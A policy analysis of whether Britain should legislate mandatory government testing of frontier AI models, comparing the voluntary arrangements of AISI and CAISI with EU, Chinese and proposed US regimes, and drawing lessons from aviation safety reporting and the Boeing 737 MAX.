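The report's economic case is that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and suggests that Britain could also export its expertise in AI testing. The estimates do not show that regulation would increase AI's contribution, and a law that built trust but delayed launches could raise or lower it.

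The committee accepts that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. It therefore recommends combining domestic laws with an international convention on AI safety, and it is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure one in 2027. It also proposes a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would not need rewriting each time models gained a new ability.

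Both committees want statutory powers, but a bill that met all their demands would have to cover prisons, employers, deepfakes and data protection as well as the handful of companies mentioned in Labour's manifesto. A shorter bill on access to frontier models would be easier to draft and pass, though it would not help most of the people the human rights committee is worried about.

### The government's response

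Ministers had already announced a more limited measure. Narayan was due to warn in a speech on 12 October that the leading laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, that would tighten the rules on reporting AI-related security breaches for companies that run critical national infrastructure.

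The reporting duty would therefore fall on businesses that suffer attacks, such as energy suppliers, not on the developers whose models might be involved. This fits the government's preference for regulating at the point of use. Three days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents with their models, so the American government was asking more of developers here than the British government was. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a British government that could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

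On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Doha that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. She compared this to safety assessment in aviation and medicine and wanted it to cover open-weight models too. She also contrasted AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, over 25,000 times as much. Most of that worldwide spending has nothing to do with safety.

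The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that if Britain legislated, it might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, also relays a Guardian report that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Ministers had talked for two years about regulating AI at the point of use, but now a cabinet minister was citing Britain's dependence on foreign developers as a reason not to legislate.

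Reynolds was wrong if he meant literally that no single country could pass such a law, because China requires an assessment before any public launch. His stronger point is that Britain can't make American developers accept a test if they would rather give up British customers. However, he was answering calls to slow AI development as well as calls to test it. A developer might give up the British market to avoid a limit on how fast it can train models, but it is much less likely to do so over a test it already lets AISI run voluntarily.

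The officials' fear about AISI is more specific and has some support, since access did disappear almost overnight in September. But Britain had no testing law at the time. It had kept its arrangements voluntary, partly to stay on good terms with Washington, and the White House intervened anyway. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right, but that power would give Britain a claim only on products like Opus 5.5, not on a model like Mythos 5.1, which its developer offers only to Americans.

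Burnham favours seeking international agreement first. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of introducing British protections before the negotiations finish.

An agreement that included the United States would solve the problem that a British statute cannot, because the US government would have accepted that allied governments may test American models. Such an agreement would be hard to reach. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and the White House Accord he hosted in 2026 relies on their voluntary pledges. Developers will also release many more models before the G20 agrees on anything. A narrow British law on access could be in force sooner, and if it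 copied the standards under negotiation, developers would have less reason to treat it as a separate burden.

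## Would regulation strain or strengthen cooperation?

A law requiring developers to submit their models for government testing could reduce the help that testers now get voluntarily, or make that help more dependable. Existing arrangements and the main proposals differ a good deal in who sees a model, who publishes findings and who can stop a release.

| Case | Basis for access | Who sees the model, and when | Who publishes | Who can stop a release |
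|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Agreement | AISI, usually before release | AISI, selectively | Only the developer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Agreement | AISI, while the public had no access | AISI | Anthropic, which held it back |
| CAISI | Agreement | CAISI and other agencies, before and after release | CAISI, lately only on Chinese models | Only the developer |
| Claude Fable 5 | Agreement | American and British testers, before release | Anthropic | Commerce Department, after release |
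| Executive Order 14409 | Agreement, under pressure | Federal officials, up to 30 days before trusted partners | Nobody so far | Officially only the developer |
| EU AI Act | Statute | AI Office on demand, perhaps only after release | No duty to publish test results | European Commission, after release |
| China | Regulation | Local officials, before public launch | Officials, but only the names of services that pass | Cyberspace Administration, before launch |
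| California, New York and Illinois | None for officials | No official | Developers | Only the developer |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Statute | Licensed private verifiers, every six months | Developer, with redactions | Commerce Department, in an emergency |
| Labour's planned British bill (never introduced) | Statute | AISI | Unknown | Unknown |

In all of these cases the developer has the model before any official does, and only China makes developers wait for officials before a public launch. The arrangements differ most in what happens when a developer refuses access. AISI can only ask again, the European Commission can impose a fine, and Chinese officials can keep the service off the market. AISI has no legal power, yet it has been more open than the European or Chinese authorities, publishing more about named frontier models. The body that tests a model is also not always the one that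 can remove it from the market. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its release, but export officials removed it.

### Why a law might strain cooperation

Testers need things that a legislature would struggle to list. The AI Security Institute counts "privileged access to their development approaches" among the benefits of working closely with AI companies, and Whittaker notes that the institute has described developers as providing "deep system access". In OpenAI's case, that access included the written reasoning of a safety monitor, which few legislators would have thought to ask for in 2023. Testers also need engineers who answer questions promptly and point out where a safeguard is likely to break, and a law can't compel that kind of help even if it requires a company to send an engineer.

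Legislators can avoid part of this problem by writing powers in general terms, as the EU did when it let the Commission request access through "other technical means". They can also set a minimum and leave developers free to give more. Company lawyers may still treat the minimum as a maximum, but that has not happened so far. Developers of the most powerful models have had legal duties in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, yet in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave private evaluators closer access than before. This is only modest evidence against the worry, because neither law gives officials routine access to unreleased models and both companies were under pressure after their agents' attacks.

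A second worry is that companies will volunteer less information to a body that can punish them. This is what Castro meant when he called the American government a collaborator and the EU an adversary. An engineer who finds a weakness a week before launch has more reason to tell a tester who will help fix it than an official who might cancel the launch.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. After the Fable 5 order, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that developers might become less open with the American government. In the following months, OpenAI let officials review GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic promised earlier access to its models. So the threat of punishment did not stop companies from submitting models, and may have encouraged them. But outsiders who can see how many models a company submits still can't tell how many weaknesses it chooses not to mention, so Murphy's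 concern about openness remains.

Companies may also cooperate less because they fear leaks. Ball and Frazier argue that the American cyber-defence agency, CISA, would have to protect what it learns about models as carefully as it protects security researchers' reports of software flaws. Otherwise developers would conclude that "cooperation invites leakage rather than partnership". This is a reason for strict confidentiality whether testing is voluntary or required. A statute might even help, because it can make leaking a developer's secrets a crime.

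Rules also go out of date. If a law had fixed the token budgets that AISI once used, developers could now comply and truthfully report that their models cannot carry out AISI's simulated network attack. Voluntary agreements are easier to update. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic less than two years after signing them.

This is a good argument against putting test methods in a statute, but a poor one against putting access there, because testers will need access to the model however the tests change. The EU leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for new laws but accepts that regulation must become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

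The last objection is that government approval slows releases. Castro points out that the American aviation regulator takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop a model in months. He also expects approval to become political. He argued in May 2026 that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked much different if the government had been able to hold up the company's releases. A month later, the Commerce Department partly proved him right by forcing Anthropic's models offline, though it didn't need an approval law to do so.

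Helen Toner, who leads CSET, argues in a May 2026 article on Encode's website that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use their models internally, and that a barrier to release does nothing about those risks. She adds that such a barrier lengthens the time in which a company has a powerful model that the public and independent experts can't examine. In the same article, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute warns that approval would create "a false sense of security", and Nathan Calvin of Encode worries that people would be less vigilant after a release.

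Toner's point is a strong argument against long reviews. But all three object to approval, and a law could require developers to give the government access to a model without making release depend on approval. Developers can hand over a model while they prepare for launch, as companies already do for AISI, so the test need not delay release. False reassurance is a problem even without a law. Anthropic cited thousands of hours of outside and internal red-teaming when it defended Fable 5.

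### Why a law might strengthen cooperation

Developers can withdraw voluntary access, and governments can interfere with it. In August 2026 Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that AISI's partnership with the American government was "very robust". The next month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI. The request lasted only 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that AISI can no longer take its access for granted.

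They do not recommend a law. They want AISI to reduce its dependence on early access by helping British testing firms grow and researching subjects such as how to identify and trace AI agents. AISI would then have useful work to do if access were interrupted, but it could not use that work to tell ministers what an unreleased model can do. Hatheway objects more fundamentally that a system depending on "which CEO is in charge" is not a safety regime.

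A law would protect access best if it were passed in the country where the developer is based. The September episode is therefore better evidence for an American law, or for an agreement between the two governments, than for a British law alone.

A law could also help careful developers, who may lose customers to rivals that skip the test, by making every developer wait. This argument is weaker than it would have been in 2023, because the five leading American developers with CAISI agreements already accept testing. It matters more for companies that might join the leaders later. No domestic law can make competition completely equal, since people can still download foreign models that never went through the test. A law would also burden small companies more than large ones unless, like the FRONTIER Act, it exempted them.

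Clear rules might also replace improvised orders. According to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), officials had begun deciding by July which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the US government as using economic coercion to regain control of frontier AI, "with little mention of regulation".

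This unpredictability gives developers a reason to withhold worrying results, because they don't know what officials will do with them. A developer that knows the threshold for action can report everything below it without much fear. But a new law would make the government's response predictable only if officials had to use it. If Congress passed a careful procedure for suspending models but left the Commerce Department free to use export controls, developers would have to worry about both.

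### Regulatory capture

Supporters of a law also fear that a tester dependent on developers' goodwill will soften its findings, which is one route to regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler described another in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries often want regulation because it protects them from competitors.

AISI has published unwelcome findings about named models even though it depends on developers for access. A legal right of access would still help, because a developer could no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. But AISI would still depend on the industry for staff. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, so any government tester will have to recruit from the companies it examines and will often lose staff to them.

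Funding is easier to deal with. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024 that fees or levies on the industry might be needed to pay for regulation, as they are in finance and pharmaceuticals. A compulsory levy gives a company less influence than a gift, because the company can't threaten to stop paying. Parliament would have to set the rate in advance and keep it independent of test results.

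Pressure on a tester to stay quiet can come from government as well as from developers. Administration officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends that Congress permanently authorise a testing agency staffed by well-paid, nonpartisan experts. Permanent authorisation would make the agency harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop an official from blocking a report. A duty to publish at least the scores for each model, with narrow exceptions for security, would do more to prevent that.

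The kind of regulatory capture Stigler described gets worse as a regulator gains power, because a company that wants to hold back its rivals has far more to gain from influencing a body that issues licences than from influencing a tester that can't block anything. The largest American developers saw the White House framework before their smaller competitors, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped write the standard that Chinese models must meet.

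Some industry involvement is unavoidable, because developers know the most about their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that drug companies help regulators decide what clinical trials should measure, though the regulator has the final say. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations with companies. Classified benchmarks make this difficult for AI. Giving a few independent experts security clearance would be a partial substitute, but only if they were free to disagree publicly.

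### Illustration: a developer decides whether to submit a model

A simple calculation shows when a developer would volunteer for a test and what a penalty can change. All the figures are invented and are in millions of dollars. Let B be the benefit of the test to the developer, from fixing weaknesses and gaining customers' trust. D is the cost of delay, p the chance that submitting the model leads officials to block it, and L the loss if they do. The developer submits if

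B > D + pL.

Suppose B = 30, D = 10, p = 0.05 and L = 200. The expected cost is 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20, which is less than B, so the developer submits. If p rises to 0.15, the expected cost becomes 10 + 0.15 × 200 = 40 and the developer refuses. The expected cost equals B at p = 0.10.

Developers know more than anyone else about how their models are likely to perform, so the models they most expect to do badly in government tests will often be the dangerous ones. If developers can withhold those models, a voluntary system could work well for years and then lose access to the model that most needs testing.

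Now suppose a law makes refusal cost an expected 90, for example through a 90 per cent chance of a fine of 100. Submitting at p = 0.15 leaves the developer 10 worse off than if there were no test, but refusing leaves it 90 worse off, so it submits. A law can also reduce D, the cost of delay. If 7 of the 10 that delay costs comes from customers who leave for rivals that don't wait, a rule that makes every rival wait cuts D to 3. The developer would then volunteer at any p below 0.135, even without a fine.

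The penalty gives the developer no reason to disclose more than the law requires. Suppose the developer knows of a weakness that it has no duty to mention. Telling the testers would bring help worth 5 but raise the chance of a block by five percentage points, an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10, so the developer keeps quiet. The fine of 90 makes no difference because it applies only to refusing the test.

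Legislators could get a developer to disclose known weaknesses in two ways. They could require disclosure, although officials would find it hard to prove what the company knew. Or they could make sure that disclosing an ordinary weakness doesn't raise the chance of a block. In the calculation, p should count only the extra risk that comes from submitting a model for testing. Amazon found the Fable 5 bypass on its own, so keeping the model away from government testers would not have protected Anthropic from the June order.

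### Candour and dependence in aviation

American aviation has been trying for half a century to make disclosure safe. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, set up a programme in 1975 for pilots and others to report mistakes. It soon decided that the programme would work better if someone other than the regulator received the reports, so NASA took over that job in 1976 and still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or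 a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it another way. NASA has received more than two million reports.

The system is good evidence for separating the people who collect information from the people who punish. But pilots value the protection that comes with a report because the FAA can suspend their licences, so the system doesn't show that people are candid only when no law applies. A testing law could offer developers a similar bargain, in which a company that promptly tells the tester about a weakness and fixes it can't be fined for having had it.

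AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous than the pilots who report to NASA. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only about five leading American developers, and a description of an unusual safety filter could reveal which of them built it. A single report could also reveal a much greater danger. NASA can keep a pilot's altitude mistake from the FAA without much harm, but a government tester could not keep quiet about a model that helps people make biological weapons. NASA's system would transfer more easily to the developers' employees, who number in the thousands and could confidentially report problems that their employers might not want to disclose.

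The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of depending on the company being examined. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying a design on its behalf. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to the MAX, and a faulty reading from a single sensor could cause it to push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

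In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator had failed to pass on concerns. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

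AISI is more independent than those representatives were, because its staff are paid by the government rather than by the company they evaluate. The private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would fall in between, since developers would choose and pay them but not employ them. Flawed testing may also go undetected for longer than flawed certification, because a crash exposes a bad certification, whereas a model that passed a poor test could be in use for a long time before anyone noticed the problem.

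The Boeing case complicates the argument for a testing law. The FAA could demand Boeing's data and refuse to certify the aircraft, powers that AISI lacks, and Boeing still misled it. The FAA needed enough engineers of its own who understood the software, and managers who would back them. A legal right to see a model would likewise be of little use to a testing body that relied on the developer to explain the model.

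### A duty to give access, without a power to block

The most modest kind of testing law would require developers to give a government tester access to their frontier models but let the developers decide whether to release them. OpenAI has proposed a version of this for the United States, and Labour's abandoned bill would have given AISI a right to access models. Toner would also rather give officials early access and an advisory role than a veto.

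The design deals directly with refusal, for every developer at once. It also keeps p low, so developers have less reason to hide things. It avoids most objections about delay, political favouritism and false reassurance because no official approves anything. The law could let the tester choose the tests and require only that the tester have working access to the model and its safeguards for a minimum period.

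AISI cannot veto a release, but its findings have led developers to repair safeguards and helped British officials advise businesses. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore went too far when it argued in 2024 that testing means little unless a regulator can refuse approval. Its objection is right, however, about the rare case in which a developer reads an alarming result and releases the model anyway. A public body other than AISI would then need the power to act.

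The design has an extra problem in Britain because most of the developers are abroad. Constantin reports that Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds thinks a country with rules but no AI companies is no better off than one with companies but no rules. He also argues, according to Business Quarter, that Britain needs the newest models to deal with AI's security risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, by contrast, thought Britain could make access to models a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. A duty to provide access is the kind of law companies are most likely to accept, because most of them already provide it.

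### A tester separate from the regulator

A government could instead have one body test models and help developers fix them, and another enforce the law. The Commons business committee's report points towards this arrangement, since the committee wants a power to halt releases but stresses that AISI is not a regulator. According to MLex, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a dedicated regulator in July 2026 that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it identified harms.

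Separating testing from regulation protects candour for the same reason that NASA's system does. It also suits the work, because testers have to experiment, admit uncertainty and change their methods often, while a regulator has to treat companies consistently and be able to defend its decisions in court.

The difficult part is deciding what the tester must report to the regulator. Developers will treat the two bodies as one if the tester reports everything, but the regulator needs to know about the dangers it exists to prevent. Under a workable rule, the tester would keep ordinary weaknesses confidential as long as the developer fixed them by an agreed date, and would report any finding above a published level of severity. The tester should have no discretion over those severe findings, because developers would lobby it to use that discretion in their favour.

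Developers also have to believe the separation is real. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and so is the export bureau that restricted Fable 5, but NASA has its own leadership and budget and takes no part in the FAA's decisions. Moving CAISI out of Commerce would be a first step toward convincing developers.

Two bodies would cost more than one and compete for the same scarce experts. British officials reportedly fear that merely creating a regulator could lead American companies to end AISI's early access to their models. The expense should be manageable, because only a few companies build frontier models and few findings would be severe enough to reach the regulator. The fear about access is harder to dismiss, though it would be odd for a company to cut off the body that helps it because a different body can fine it. Doing so would also give Parliament a strong reason to make access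 compulsory.

### Voluntary testing under threat of law

Governments can also keep testing voluntary and warn that they will legislate if developers stop cooperating. Ball and Frazier expect American developers to accept a voluntary test partly to avoid a compulsory one.

The threat of legislation may already have encouraged companies to cooperate in Britain. When AISI published its first pre-deployment evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, ministers were still preparing a bill that would have made access to models before release compulsory. The companies have not said that the bill influenced them, and they kept sharing models after the government shelved it, so the threat can't be the whole explanation.

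Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation explains when such threats work. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator uses persuasion, and most companies cooperate. Those that refuse face warnings, then fines, and finally the loss of their licence. Persuasion works because companies know about the penalties, and they accept the penalties more readily because the regulator tried persuasion first.

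The EU has come closest to having a full range of enforcement steps. Its AI Office starts with informal dialogue and can move on to formal questions, its own tests, fines and a recall. In June 2026 the American government had very little between informal contact and its most severe powers, so it went from phone calls to taking two models off the market in a single day. Britain has only the informal step and no formal powers to follow it.

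British ministers have tried to make up for this by keeping their options open. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But he has not said what would trigger a law, and in December Reynolds publicly argued against one. Ministers have been promising and postponing a law since 2024, so developers have little reason to expect one soon.

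Parliament could make the threat credible by passing an access law now and letting ministers bring it into force later. The law would name the events that would allow this, such as a developer releasing a frontier model without giving AISI at least three weeks to test it. Nothing would change for developers that kept cooperating, but any developer considering refusal would know that ministers could respond within days, without waiting for a new bill to pass.
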